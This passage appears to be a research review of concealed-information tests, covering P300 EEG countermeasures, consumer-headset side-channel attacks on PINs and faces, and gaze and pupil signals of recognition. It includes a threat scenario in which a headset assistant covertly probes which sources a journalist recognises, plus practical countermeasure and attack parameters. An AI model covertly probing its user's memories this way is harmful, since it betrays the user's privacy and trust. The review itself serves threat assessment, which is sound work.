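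In the second experiment, people concealed their own birth date in three weekly sessions. The hit rate was 92 percent in the first week, 50 percent in the second, when they used countermeasures, and 58 percent in the third, when the researchers told them to stop. A comparison group that never learned the countermeasures stayed above 90 percent in all three weeks, so repeating the test didn't cause the lower rate in the third week. Using countermeasures apparently made people harder to read even after they stopped.

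People who use countermeasures tend to press the buttons more slowly, which might alert an examiner. In the mock crime, though, five of the 11 trained culprits responded as quickly as untrained ones, and the test missed all five.

In *The role of psychophysiology in forensic assessments*, Mertens and Allen (2008) repeated the work with a virtual-reality crime and several countermeasures. Their test detected only 47 percent of the culprits who used no countermeasures. The table compares these results with those for the complex trial protocol. Each group had between 11 and 16 people, so one person's result changes a group's percentage by six to nine points.

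| Protocol and concealed item | Caught without countermeasures | Caught with countermeasures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stimulus, details of a mock crime | 82% | 18% | Rosenfeld and colleagues |
| Three-stimulus, own birth date | 92% | 50% | Rosenfeld and colleagues |
| Three-stimulus, details of a virtual-reality crime | 47% | 11–27% | Mertens and Allen |
| Complex trial, own birth date | 92% | 91% | Rosenfeld |
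| Complex trial, item stolen in a mock theft | 83% | 100% | Rosenfeld |
| Complex trial, own surname | 93% | 80–88% | Knappe and colleagues, listing Lukács's results |

*Countermeasure Mechanisms in a P300-Based Concealed Information Test* (Meixner and Rosenfeld, 2010) offers a partial explanation for why the complex trial protocol resists countermeasures. If a person makes a hidden response to every irrelevant item, the probe is the only item without one, which makes it stand out even more. Meixner and Rosenfeld tested this by having people openly respond to every item except the probe, and the P300 to the probe grew. Countermeasures also slow responses in this protocol. In the mock theft, the group that used them took 300 to 800 milliseconds longer to respond than in a baseline session.

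Lukács and colleagues found a weak point in the protocol in the first test of it outside Rosenfeld's laboratory. They had some participants use a simpler countermeasure, silently saying one word for two of the six irrelevant items and another word for everything else, including the probe. The two chosen items then became rare and meaningful, like the probe. The protocol still worked when the researchers compared the probe with the average of all the irrelevant items, but countermeasures often defeated it when they compared the probe with whichever irrelevant item had the largest wave.

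Only an examiner who already knows the right answer can use the safer comparison, so people who know about the test can fool a search for an unknown answer more easily than a check on a known detail. Rosenfeld thinks this countermeasure is difficult and takes a lot of practice.

Rosenfeld, Hu and colleagues acknowledge in *Review of recent studies and issues regarding the P300-based complex trial protocol* (2013) that the protocol's accuracy in mock crimes had slipped from 90 to 75 percent. They report that several changes restored it, including giving people feedback during the test and using an earlier brain wave, the N200, as well as the P300.

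A second way to resist countermeasures is rapid serial visual presentation, which shows items so quickly that people barely perceive any except those that matter to them. A person can't make a hidden response to an item they never consciously saw. In *Countering Countermeasures* (2014), Bowman, Filetti and colleagues showed a fast stream of first names to people who were lying about their own identity and trying a series of countermeasures. The method still detected the lie despite every countermeasure.

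According to the abstract of a later talk at MIT, the same technique can detect when an individual recognizes familiar faces, familiar places and their own email address. People know all of these very well, so the results may not extend to a face seen once. But they suggest that how well a headset wearer can resist depends partly on how fast the system can change the picture.

### People who aren't denying anything

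In most of these experiments, people press a button to deny that they recognize the probe. A headset wearer who doesn't know about the test doesn't make this denial, so the test may have a lower hit rate for them than it does in the experiments.

Verschuere, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2009), in *The role of deception in P300 memory detection*, tested 34 volunteers, using each person's own name as the probe. The test detected recognition in 75 percent of the 16 who denied that the name was theirs and 44 percent of the 18 who answered truthfully. In the truthful group as a whole, the name still produced a larger P300 than the other items did, so recognition alone produces a response. But the test missed more than half of the people who weren't hiding their name, even though a person's own name is about the easiest possible item.

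The groups were small, and a gap this large in hit rates would arise by chance about one time in ten. A 2012 experiment in Rosenfeld's laboratory found a difference in the same direction, with a hit rate of ten out of ten in a condition that emphasized deception and five out of ten in the control condition.

Two other results point in the opposite direction. In the jewelry theft described earlier, the witnesses who responded naturally had a much larger P300 for the earrings than the thieves who tried to hide their reactions. And in a 1991 study by Lawrence Farwell and Emanuel Donchin at the University of Illinois, four people who had admitted to minor wrongdoing had to count the targets and ignore everything else, but details of their own offenses still produced a P300.

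Denial probably helps by making the probe more important to the person, but it isn't necessary, and trying to suppress a reaction may counteract its effect. For unsuspecting people, the 44 percent figure is a better starting point than the 75 percent figure, but it comes from only 18 people.

### Details people barely remember

Knappe and colleagues found an average effect size (d) of 1.95 for tests using personal details and 1.11 for tests using mock crimes. A person has seen their own name many thousands of times, while a burglar may never have looked at the color of the paper lining a drawer.

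Brain-wave tests detect concealed knowledge more easily when the person learned the item deeply. In *Examining levels of processing using verbal & pictorial stimuli*, Funicelli, Salphati and colleagues (2023) had participants in a mock theft process the item either shallowly or deeply, then tested them with words or pictures. In the deep group, d was 2.17 with pictures and 0.64 with words, compared with 0.95 and 0.43 in the shallow group. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only about 14 people. Still, an examiner who uses words to test for something a suspect saw briefly should expect to miss many people.

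Memory also fades. In one experiment that Rosenfeld reviews, people watched a video of a man stealing a laptop and later saw his face in a series with five strangers. The P300 picked out the thief for 79 percent of viewers after a minute, 83 percent after an hour and 58 percent after a week. This may be the closest of these studies to the headset case, because it tested a newly learned face and the viewers had done nothing wrong. A journalist would know a regular source much better than these viewers knew the thief, but might not know an occasional contact any better.

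Some well-known results come from people who had rehearsed what they were supposed to know. In Farwell and Donchin's mock espionage experiment, participants practiced the details until they knew them perfectly. Rosenfeld's laboratory made a related mistake in an early study by having students tick their past misdeeds on a list beforehand. The laboratory later dropped the list and asked only about cheating on tests. About 87 percent of the verdicts were right, so the method can work on a real, unrehearsed memory, at least for something as memorable as one's own cheating.

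People can also be sure of memories that are wrong. Allen and Mertens (2009), in *Limitations to the detection of deception*, found that brain waves were poor at separating true recollections from false ones. A test can show that an item seems familiar to a person even when the person's memory of it is false.

Familiar irrelevant items cause a similar loss, as in Kim and colleagues' staged theft, where the bootstrap missed half of the thieves. A neural network did better, but it depended partly on artificial training examples, which the researchers made by mixing 90 percent of one participant's recordings with 10 percent from others. Without these examples, it caught as many thieves but flagged four innocent people instead of one. The network may also be harder to apply to other cases than the bootstrap. It learned from other people who had taken part in the same staged theft and seen the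 same words, and Kim and colleagues did not test it on a different crime.

### Brain fingerprinting and police use

Farwell later promoted a P300 test under the name "brain fingerprinting." It differs from Rosenfeld's method mainly in that it compares the shapes of the waves instead of their sizes. The test classifies a person as knowledgeable if the wave for the probe resembles the wave for the target, and as unknowing if it resembles the wave for the irrelevant items. Unclear cases count as indeterminate.

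In a 2012 review, Farwell reported that tests in more than 200 cases were 100 percent accurate. Meijer, Ben-Shakhar, Donchin and colleagues checked the 13 studies in the review and found that only two peer-reviewed articles, with 30 participants in total, supported them. Farwell's review counted the 20 people in one study as 40 participants because each took the test twice, and it counted another four people in more than one study.

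The published tests produced 48 correct verdicts, no wrong ones and six indeterminate ones. Counting the indeterminate results as failures gives a success rate of 89 percent. With no errors in 48 verdicts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. Most of these participants had also rehearsed the details.

Farwell attributes other laboratories' weaker results to their failure to meet his 20 standards for brain fingerprinting tests. Meijer and colleagues reply that the standards are Farwell's personal views and that his own 1991 study with Donchin breaks at least three of them. When Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues applied Farwell's analysis in their 2004 experiment, it identified only six of the 11 untrained culprits, but ten of 11 in a separate group of advanced students, who were probably more motivated. The difference supports Farwell's point that the way people take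 part affects the results, but suspects may be less cooperative than advanced psychology students.

Evidence from real investigations is scarce. In 2004, Rosenfeld and colleagues knew of only one published field study of a brain-wave test. In that 1993 study, the test's accuracy was close to chance.

Police in India have used a related EEG method, brain electrical oscillation signature profiling, in which a suspect listens silently to statements about a crime. In 2008 a court in Pune convicted a student, Aditi Sharma, of murder after such a test. The method's developers believe it can distinguish memories of doing something from secondhand knowledge, which is much harder than detecting recognition. The conviction can't confirm the test result, because the court relied partly on that result to reach its verdict.

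## Judging leaks from consumer brain-wave headsets

People can buy an EEG headset to play games, meditate or sleep better, and they use it without an examiner. If an app controls what appears on the screen and can read the EEG, its developer could run a concealed information test that the wearer never agreed to.

The developer has some disadvantages compared with a laboratory. They usually have to search for an unknown answer, a wearer who isn't denying anything probably responds more weakly, and nobody checks that the electrodes touch the skin or that the wearer is watching. But the developer may have hours of recordings, and an unsuspecting wearer has no reason to use countermeasures.

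Three studies from 2012 to 2018 are still the main evidence on how well this could work. Only the earliest used a consumer headset.

### A gaming headset and six secrets

For *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Martinovic, Davies and colleagues (2012) recorded EEG from 28 computer science students wearing an Emotiv EPOC, a 14-electrode headset for gamers. They assumed the attacker was an ordinary developer selling an app through the headset maker's store. At the time, the software tools for these headsets gave every such app access to the raw EEG and full control of the screen.

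To calibrate the program, each student first counted how often one digit appeared in a random series, and the program learned how the student's brain response to that digit differed from the response to the others. In each later task, which took about 90 seconds, words or pictures flashed many times in random order, for a quarter of a second each time. The program scored each recording by how closely it resembled the response to the counted digit, then added up the scores for each item and ranked the items.

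| Secret | Right by chance | Right on the first guess | What drew attention to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit of a PIN | 10% | 20% | Students knew they would have to type it afterward |
| Bank, from debit cards | 10% | 20% | A question on the screen |
| Bank, from cash machines | 10% | 20% or almost 30% (the paper gives both) | A question on the screen |
| A known face | 9% | 20% | A question on the screen |
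| Area of residence | About 7% | 30% | Students counted the correct answer |
| Month of birth | 8% | Almost 60% | A question on the screen |

The bank task originally used the logos of ten banks, and it failed. The researchers learned from early participants that everyone recognized all the logos, so the logo of a student's own bank didn't stand out. They switched to photographs of cash machines and debit cards because people may know only what their own bank's look like.

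The apparently strong location result comes from cooperative users, so it doesn't indicate what an app could learn from someone who isn't helping. Students saw a map of the area around campus with a different zone highlighted each time, and counted how often their own zone came up. Counting an item makes it matter to the viewer, which is why the calibration also used counting. Martinovic and colleagues included this task to show how much a user's help improves detection.

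The birth-month result is the most persuasive of the six. The students didn't count anything, and the right answer differed from student to student, so the look of a particular word can't explain the result. People also know their birth month extremely well. But the screen asked "When were you born?" just before the months appeared, which probably made students watch for the answer. A real app could ask the same question, though the wearer might wonder why.

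The results near 20 percent are much weaker. In the PIN task, guessing would get a digit right for six or more of the 28 students about one time in 18, and the researchers tried three versions of the detector. The PIN was also a new one that students had memorized for the experiment. Even if all four digits leaked at this rate, an attacker would get the whole PIN right only one time in 625, compared with one in 10,000 by guessing.

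The reported reductions in uncertainty need a similar discount. The best method reduced uncertainty by 10 to 20 percent in most tasks and by 43 percent for birth months. Martinovic and colleagues calculated these reductions from how often the right answer landed in each rank. With only 28 people, even random guesses would land unevenly across the ranks, and the calculation counts that unevenness as information. Random guesses among ten options would appear to reduce uncertainty by about 7 percent. The birth-month figure is far above that, but some of the others are not.

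One version of the detector calibrated itself without the wearer's help. It learned from the face task instead of the counting task, assuming that every student knew Barack Obama, then the US president, and that none knew the ten strangers shown with him. Whether calibrated on faces or by counting, this method reduced uncertainty by only 7 to 18 percent, so some of the apparent leak may come from the small sample. Martinovic and colleagues also point out that a developer could present calibration by counting as the normal setup of a game, which would give better results than the face task.

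The face task comes closest to the journalist's situation, but its design was the weakest. Every student had the same correct answer, the photograph of Obama, and nobody in the study failed to recognize him. If his photograph stood out from the other ten for some reason other than recognition, the detector would have produced the same result. A president is also much more familiar than an occasional contact.

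A headset used at home could leak less or more than the one in the experiment did. An operator fitted the headset and asked the students to sit still and keep their faces relaxed, while a real player talks and moves. But most of the EPOC's electrodes are toward the front of the head, where they are useful for reading facial expressions, and the P300 is strongest farther back. A headset with better-placed electrodes might reveal more.

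### Faces hidden in a film

In the 2012 study, the wearer could see the pictures and might become suspicious. Frank, Hwu and colleagues (2017), in *Using EEG-Based BCI Devices to Subliminally Probe for Private Information*, tried to hide the pictures. They had 27 students watch 15 minutes of Charlie Chaplin's *The Gold Rush*, a flickering black-and-white film that helps conceal extra images. Every five seconds, either a portrait of Obama or a blurred face appeared for 13.3 milliseconds, one frame on their screen.

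After calibration on a counting task, the detector had to choose among Obama, the blurred face, and stretches of film with no added image. It chose Obama for 18 of the 27 students. Random guessing would choose him for nine students on average, and for 18 or more in only about one of every 2,500 repeats of the experiment. Frank and colleagues describe the detector's result as a 21 percent reduction in uncertainty.

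The detector clearly picked up something, but it may not have been recognition. Obama's face was sharp, always appeared in the top right corner, and was shown only every fourth time. The other face was blurred and rotated among the other three corners. Any of these differences could produce a distinctive response in someone who had never heard of Obama. To separate them from familiarity, the researchers would have had to show sharp portraits of strangers in the same corner equally often, or show the same film to people who didn't know his face. They did neither, so 18 out of 27 isn't a reliable hit rate for recognition.

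The images also didn't stay hidden from everyone. Seven students reported seeing Obama, five noticed nothing unusual, and three noticed something but couldn't say what it was. The rest saw a face or have no recorded answer. The detector was right for most students at every level of awareness. This is some evidence that it doesn't depend on conscious perception, but the groups are very small.

Frank and colleagues used a laboratory system with 64 electrodes and conducting gel that took 1,024 measurements a second. The EPOC, a consumer headset, took 128 a second from 14 electrodes. Later papers sometimes wrongly present the work by Frank and colleagues as an attack on consumer headsets, as *BrainPhone* (Mandal, Arisoy and colleagues, 2026) does in its review of earlier work.

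In *Excuse Me, Do I Know You From Somewhere?* (2017), Bellman, Vargas Martin and colleagues used a consumer headset and report that they could easily identify faces that people recognized unconsciously. But they had sorted the pictures in advance by which ones they expected people to recognize, so differences between the sets of pictures could have affected the EEG even if participants recognized none of the faces.

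### Six PIN codes and the value of calibration

*Side-Channel Attacks Against the Human Brain* (Lange, Massart and colleagues, 2018) measured how many times an attacker would have to show an item. Eight people told the researchers the four-digit PIN they used most. Each person then watched that PIN and five random codes appear in random order, about one code per second, until every code had come up 150 times. A laboratory cap with 32 electrodes recorded their EEG, and the researchers discarded recordings that contained blinks.

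Seven of eight people leaked information about their PIN. Showing a code once revealed an average of 0.05 to 0.17 bits about whether it was the real one, depending on the person, so the detector had to combine several showings.

Training the detector produced nothing useful for the eighth person, who told the researchers afterward that one of the five random codes was also familiar. A recognition detector can't tell a PIN from an old door code or a relative's birth year. Such coincidences will occur more often as an attacker shows more codes, although the real PIN should still tend to rank near the top.

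The number of showings needed depended mainly on calibration. A calibrated detector learns from correctly labeled recordings how a person's response to the real PIN differs from their response to random codes, then applies this to new recordings. Five to ten showings of each code were enough to pick out the PIN for the people who leaked the most, and 30 to 40 for those who leaked the least. With six codes shown at one per second, that is between half a minute and four minutes of watching.

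An uncalibrated detector has to learn the pattern and find the answer from the same recordings. It treats the first code as the real one, learns how responses to it differ from responses to the other five, and measures how clear the difference is. It repeats this for every code and picks the one with the clearest difference. This took hundreds of recordings. With fewer than about 200, the results for the real PIN began to overlap with those for the random codes, and with fewer than 100 the PIN had no clear advantage. Lange and colleagues estimate that doing without calibration makes the attack five to ten times as demanding.

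The calibrated figures are a best case. The detector trained on other showings of the same six codes to the same person, so it may have learned how that person responds to particular digits. Kilgallen and colleagues found the same problem in studies that reused pictures. Anyone with labeled recordings of a person looking at their real PIN already knows the PIN, so a real attacker would have to calibrate on something else and assume that the person responds similarly to the PIN. This experiment didn't test that assumption.

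There are 10,000 possible four-digit PINs, and showing each one ten times at one per second would take about 28 hours. Lange and colleagues suggest that an attacker could show about ten codes to each of a thousand people and expect to find roughly one PIN. They conclude that stealing complete PINs this way may not be a very critical threat, and they worry more about small sets of options, such as a picture of one relative among pictures of strangers.

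The journalist's ten faces are a small set of this kind. At the calibrated rates, the assistant would need about one to seven minutes of total viewing, which it could spread over several days. This estimate assumes a laboratory cap, an attentive viewer, and a response to a source's face as strong as the response to one's own PIN.

### Who receives the raw signal

Companies now build EEG sensors into ordinary-looking headphones and earbuds. In October 2026, the Boston company Neurable launched the Neurable One, a pair of $499 wireless headphones (Leong 2026, *Neurable Launches $499 AI Headphones That Read Brain Waves*). The headphones use 12 EEG sensors to track focus and fatigue (White 2026, *Brain-sensing headphones know when your focus starts to drift*). NextSense began shipping earbuds with six EEG sensors in February 2026. The earbuds play precisely timed sounds meant to deepen sleep,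 and SoundGuys lists them at $399.99 plus a subscription (*NextSense Smartbuds bring EEG brain sensors to wireless earbuds*).

Older designs remain on sale. Emotiv sells a 14-electrode headset with the same electrode positions as the one from 2012, and a cheaper one with five electrodes. NeuroSky's MindWave has a single electrode on the forehead. *Neurotech market atlas*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports that manufacturers are also putting EEG and brain stimulation into glasses and wristbands.

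More sensors don't necessarily make a device better at detecting recognition. The Neurable One has its electrodes in the ear cushions, some distance from where the P300 is largest. In Mindwise's *Brain Data Leak Out*, a neurofeedback researcher at the University of Groningen warns that consumer headbands often pick up muscle activity or sit far from the brain regions they are supposed to monitor.

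Access to the data matters at least as much as the sensors. A recognition test needs the raw signal, meaning voltages recorded many times a second, and the time each item appeared. An app that receives only a focus score every minute could learn almost nothing about which of ten faces the wearer knows.

Some manufacturers give the raw signal to outside developers. Mandal and colleagues report that Emotiv's programming interface streams it to any app whose developer license covers EEG, and that NeuroSky's software passes it to every connected program on the same computer. A web page may also be able to read a headset through the browser's Bluetooth feature after the user agrees once to pair it. Phones ask permission before an app uses the microphone and show an indicator while it records. Mandal and colleagues found no equivalent for EEG once the headset is paired.

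The manufacturers themselves also receive data:

- **Emotiv:** In EMOTIV's *How is my data stored and used?*, the company states that it stores EEG data in its cloud and uses an anonymized version for brain research and for developing new algorithms.
- **Neeuro:** Under Neeuro's *Privacy Policy*, the company collects raw recordings. Outside developers can build on its tools, and how they handle EEG data may differ from product to product.
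- **Neurable:** A version of Neurable's health-data policy from before the new headphones states that the company collects raw EEG only from users who opt in. According to IT之家's *Neurable One头戴式耳机发布* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, Neurable processes the headphones' measurements in its cloud and keeps them for up to 18 months, though users can ask for deletion at any time. Users can also export data on the strength of different brain rhythms. Such data would be hard to use in a P300 test unless they included many values per second.

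Companies can change their policies and may not follow them. The Groningen researcher cites a 2025 investigation alleging that the company behind the FocusCalm headband collected EEG from schoolchildren and elite athletes and stored it on servers abroad. The allegations remain unproven.

Active probing also requires control over what the wearer sees or hears, which an Emotiv app developer may have. Headphone makers control the sound and can usually show images through a phone app. A person's own name can produce a P300 whether they hear it or read it. A device without EEG electrodes can't be assumed safe, since researchers have tried to infer brain responses from the motion sensors in virtual-reality headsets.

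### Detectors that need less calibration

If a detector worked on a new person immediately, a developer would not need to disguise a calibration session. Much of the research on avoiding calibration concerns P300 spellers, which are designed to help people with severe paralysis type by paying attention to the letter they want as letters flash. Long calibration is tiring for these users.

A common approach is to pretrain a model on many people's recordings so that it needs less data from each new user. *EDAPT* (2025) describes a detector that is pretrained on other people's recordings and keeps adjusting as a new person uses it. The tests included three collections of P300 recordings. *Estimating the Event-Related Potential from Few EEG Trials* (2025) describes a model that estimates a person's averaged brain response from a few recordings, even if that person was not in the training data.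 If that worked for recognition, an attacker would need to show each item fewer times.

Pretraining can help even when the pretraining recordings came from an unrelated task. In *SpellerSSL* (2025), a model without pretraining reconstructed P300 recordings with an average squared error of 161. The error fell to about 3 after pretraining on other P300 data and to about 7 after pretraining on recordings of people imagining movements. But the model still needed a calibration set, and reconstructing a signal well doesn't show that a model can detect recognition.

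Results on new people are much weaker. *The Deep-Match Framework for Event-Related Potential Detection in EEG* (2026) tested a model on detecting single brain responses in people it had not been trained on. The model's average F1 score was 0.37, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.34 for a standard network. F1 combines the share of real responses a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

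*OmniEEG-Bench* (2026) compares large pretrained EEG models on many tasks, mainly using people who were not in the training data. After further training on the task, seven of the models beat EEGConformer, a network built for specific tasks. Five beat it when the researchers trained only a simple final layer and left the pretrained part unchanged. One of the hardest tasks was identifying the kind of object a person was looking at.

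Some systems already work without calibration, but they use a different signal. The models in *Leveraging Foundation Models for Calibration-Free c-VEP BCIs* (2026) use the brain's response to flickering patterns to identify which pattern a person is looking at. That response doesn't depend on whether the person has seen the object before.

Progress on spellers will probably carry over only partly to covert tests, because people using a speller want it to work and concentrate on their letter. Kim and colleagues' neural network, which needed no earlier recordings from the people it was tested on, is more relevant, but it used laboratory EEG.

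For now, an assessor could use Lange's figure of 5 to 40 showings of each item as a cautious estimate for a well-equipped attacker, and assume that an ordinary app would need hundreds. Better pretrained models would reduce the number an ordinary app needs. They would not solve the problem of a person who knows two of the six codes, because that person's brain recognizes both.

### No newer recognition attack

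Among the EEG privacy attacks that Mandal and colleagues list, the most recent one that shows people possible answers is Lange's, from 2018. Nobody appears to have published a newer attack that uses a consumer headset to find out which faces, names or numbers a person recognizes. Nobody has published a recognition test of the new headphones or earbuds either, so their hit rates and false alarm rates are unknown.

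Recent attacks target other information. Mandal and colleagues recorded 20 people with Emotiv's current 14-electrode headset, the Epoc X, while they read digits aloud and listened to recordings of digits. Their models identified the spoken digit 88 percent of the time and the heard digit 86 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. Participants only spoke or listened, so an attacker would not need to control the screen.

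These figures are probably much too high. The researchers divided each spoken digit into 119 moments, each shorter than a hundredth of a second, and split the moments at random between training and testing. Neighboring moments from the same utterance are nearly identical, especially in the slower brain rhythms, so the model had trained on close copies of most of the moments it was tested on. It could succeed by matching each moment to its neighbors, without learning anything that would help with a new utterance.

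Another part of the same study used a sounder test, in which a separate detector had to distinguish speech from the pauses between digits in utterances that were not in its training data. It was right 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. In continuous recordings it found 77 percent of the utterances, and about 30 percent of its detections were false. The detector may have relied mostly on muscle activity, because speaking moves the face and jaw muscles, which produce much larger voltages than the brain does. An eavesdropper could still use that activity to learn when someone was talking, but not what they recognize.

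## Judging what gaze and pupil size reveal

Display headsets that let wearers select things by looking already have cameras pointed at the eyes, whereas few people own an EEG headset. The pupils react to a familiar face even when the viewer has nothing to hide, but the change is so small that ordinary differences in light can obscure it. Where people look, and for how long, also depends on whether they know the face, but at least as much on what they are trying to do.

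### How a familiar face changes the eyes

People need about two fixations to identify someone they know. They tend to look at fewer places on a familiar face than on an unfamiliar one, and to look longer at each. Their pupils also widen slightly when they see a familiar face.

Blinks and microsaccades also change when a person recognizes something. Microsaccades are tiny, mostly involuntary jumps that the eyes make about once a second while a person looks steadily at one spot. Any sudden change on a screen briefly suppresses them, and a familiar face can prolong the pause.

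Schwetlick, Graupner and colleagues (2023), in *Distinctive pupil and microsaccade-rate signatures in self-recognition*, measured how large these changes are. They photographed students from the graduating classes of two high schools in Potsdam, Germany, and showed the faces to 116 of them. The same photograph showed a classmate to some viewers and a stranger to others, so a bright or striking picture couldn't create a false difference. Each face appeared for 0.3 seconds, followed by three seconds of gray screen. The students only had to keep looking at a mark in the center, and they had nothing to conceal.

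Every face made the students' pupils shrink at first, by about 0.38 millimeters on average. As the pupils widened again, they became up to about 0.013 millimeters larger after a classmate's face than after a stranger's, a difference roughly a thirtieth of the initial shrinkage. The students' own faces had a much larger effect, up to 0.095 millimeters.

Microsaccades were about 11 percent more frequent for a stranger's face than for a classmate's between 0.3 and 0.9 seconds after the face appeared. A single viewing reveals almost nothing about whether the viewer recognized the face, because in four out of five trials the eyes made no microsaccade during the first half of that period.

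The students saw as many familiar faces as unfamiliar ones, so the pupil difference, unlike the P300, doesn't seem to require a rare item. The difference might still have been larger if familiar faces had been rarer.

The evidence on microsaccades is less consistent. Rosenzweig and Bonneh (2019), in *Familiarity revealed by involuntary eye movements on the fringe of awareness*, showed passive viewers one familiar face and seven strangers, one face per second. When the faces were easy to see, familiarity sometimes made no difference. When a second image followed so quickly that viewers barely saw the face, the familiar face suppressed microsaccades and blinks for longer than the strangers' faces did. A 2023 experiment by Chen's group with fast streams of faces found an effect of familiarity on the pupils but none on microsaccades.

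### When the viewer has nothing to hide

A headset wearer who is unaware of a test isn't denying anything, so it matters which of these signals depend on hiding.

klein Selle, Suchotzki and colleagues separated the two in *Orienting versus inhibition* (2023). In one condition participants had a motive to conceal their knowledge, and in the other they had a motive to reveal it. Their pupils widened for the known item in both conditions. Fixations and blinks gave them away only when they were concealing. Skin conductance behaved like the pupils, and heart rate behaved like the fixations and blinks, slowing only under concealment. The pupils therefore seem to reflect orienting, while fixations and blinks seem to reflect inhibition.

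*Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times* reports the same split in a face-to-face version. Participants selected a card and then dealt with a confederate posing as a mind reader. Their pupils widened more for that card than for the others, whether or not they were trying to deceive. They made fewer, longer fixations and blinked less only when they were concealing the card. When they had to answer aloud, neither their fixations nor their blinks revealed a lie.

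People who want to reveal a card still care about it, so these experiments can't show how an indifferent viewer would react. The Potsdam students come closer to indifferent viewers, since nobody asked them to do anything about the faces. So do the viewers in Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments. Their pupils widened for a parent's face while they searched for somebody else. Both groups knew that a machine was recording their eyes, but neither had a reason to conceal or reveal anything.

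For someone who doesn't know about the test, then, pupil size is the best-supported signal. According to *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test*, researchers can calibrate and run a modern eye tracker without the person noticing, which leaves little opportunity for countermeasures.

Fixations can reveal recognition even when the viewer isn't hiding it, if the viewer has a reason to judge whether a face is familiar. In one experiment, 27 students looked at strangers and at members of their own tutorial groups, whom they had known for about five months, and pressed a button to classify each face as familiar or unfamiliar. They made fewer fixations on the people they knew, both when they answered honestly and when they lied. This was partly because the picture vanished once they answered, and they answered faster for people they knew, but the difference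 was already present in the first 750 milliseconds.

In four experiments, Schwedes, Raufeisen and Wentura (2020) found a similar dependence on the task. The earliest lengthening of fixations appeared only when an item triggered both orienting and recognition and the feature that triggered orienting was relevant to the viewer's task.

An assessor should therefore ask what the wearer is doing when the faces appear. A photo app that asks people to name or sort faces gives them a reason to judge familiarity, but a slideshow doesn't, and there the pupils may be the only useful signal. A journalist who became suspicious on seeing a source's photograph might try to hide the recognition, which could add the fixation and blink effects to the pupil effect.

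### Several faces at once

A system can also show several faces together and measure which one a person looks at most. In *The revealing glance*, Schwedes and Wentura (2011) had 37 students learn 12 faces, six as "friends" and six as "foes." The students then saw lineups of six faces and had to pick out any foe but protect their friends by choosing someone else. They looked longer at the friends they were protecting than at comparable strangers.

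They looked longer still at the foes they were about to choose. A long look can therefore mean that the viewer knows the person or is about to select the picture. On a headset that people control with their eyes, the two would be hard to tell apart.

The strongest early results came from a memory task in *Do You Know Him?* (Lancry-Dayan, Nahari and colleagues, 2018). The researchers showed people four faces at a time and asked them to memorize all four. When one was a friend, people looked at that face first and then avoided it, probably because a face they already knew needed less study. A trained classifier was right more than 88 percent of the time, with an AUC of at least 0.89.

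The same laboratory then kept the display but changed the task, so that 33 students only had to report on which side of the screen a small gray dot appeared. Between about 0.5 and 2.2 seconds after the faces appeared, they looked at the familiar face more than at the others, rather than avoiding it as participants had in the memory task. The AUC fell to 0.81, and a classifier of the kind that had worked in the memory task labeled every picture as unfamiliar.

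Even the figure of 0.81 depends on a lot of data. Each student had eight familiar faces, each shown four times in a group and twice alone, and the score combined six measurements across all of these showings. It indicates how well gaze separates a person's responses to eight friends from their responses to eight strangers. The headset assistant would have to pick out a single source with much less data to average.

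A covert detector would also need to know what the wearer was trying to do, because people look away from known faces when memorizing and toward them when just exploring the picture. A detector trained in one situation could get the answer backward in the other.

A question can make people look much longer at an item they recognize. In the study described earlier, Milosavljević and colleagues showed people four pictures of objects after an unfinished sentence, such as "From the professor's office, I stole." One group had learned the details of the theft from a newspaper article and had no reason to hide them. On average, they spent 25 percentage points more of their viewing time on the stolen item than on a matched control item. Classifiers distinguished this group from people who knew nothing about the theft with up to 92 percent accuracy.

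These participants had seen pictures of the items shortly before the test, and the sentence told them what to look for. Without such a prompt, the preference would probably be weaker. The preference they showed also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

### Trying to look at every face alike

Because people can steer their gaze, the obvious countermeasure is to look at all the pictures in the same way. When Lancry-Dayan's participants tried this in the memory task, they could partly control the first glance toward the friend's face but couldn't stop avoiding the face afterward. Another 28 students succeeded in the dot task. Someone who has to memorize faces can't easily give up the strategy that makes memorizing efficient, whereas the dot task leaves people free to look anywhere.

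Millen and Hancock (2019), in *Eye see through you! Eye tracking unmasks concealed face recognition despite countermeasures*, showed 48 psychology students photographs of single faces, some of their own lecturers and some of strangers. In each round, the students had to deny knowing one lecturer and honestly identify another. Half received no advice on how to hide their recognition, and the other half had to move their eyes over every face in a fixed order: forehead, ears and eyes, then nose, mouth and chin.

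The fixed order hid some differences and exposed others. The table gives AUCs from the three experiments.

| Task and measure | Told only to hide recognition | Told to look at every face alike |
|---|---|---|
| Memorize four faces, all measures combined | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Find a dot on one of four faces, all measures combined | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Deny knowing a single face, average length of fixations | 0.67 | 0.74 |
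| Deny knowing a single face, number of facial areas viewed | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Deny knowing a single face, share of fixations on the eyes | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Students without a strategy looked at the lecturers' eyes far more than at strangers' eyes, which was the clearest sign of recognition. The fixed order eliminated this sign, but students who followed it made about ten fixations per face instead of about two, which gave other signs a chance to appear. Millen and Hancock suggest that the best way to hide recognition may be to keep the eyes on the center of the screen, though longer fixations could still reveal it.

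Fixation length was the only one of the three measures that worked in both groups, so an examiner who can't tell whether someone is using a strategy would have to rely on it. It is a weak test. If the scores follow a bell curve, AUCs of 0.67 and 0.74 mean that a threshold with a 10 percent false alarm rate catches only about 25 to 35 percent of the people who know the face. Also, no one who lacked all knowledge of the faces took the test. The researchers simulated such people using each participant's own responses to strangers.

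*Resistance of a short-term memory concealed information test with famous faces* (Delmas, Ciocan and colleagues, 2023) examined the memory version with celebrities. Milosavljević and colleagues cite it, along with work by Lancry-Dayan and colleagues, as evidence that a memory task makes gaze hard to control. The test Milosavljević and colleagues ran themselves had no memory task. The 25 students who had committed the theft wanted to avoid detection, and though nobody had taught them a strategy, they looked at the stolen items for almost exactly as long as the control items. Classifiers comparing them with 25 students who knew nothing of the theft were right 50 to 66 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

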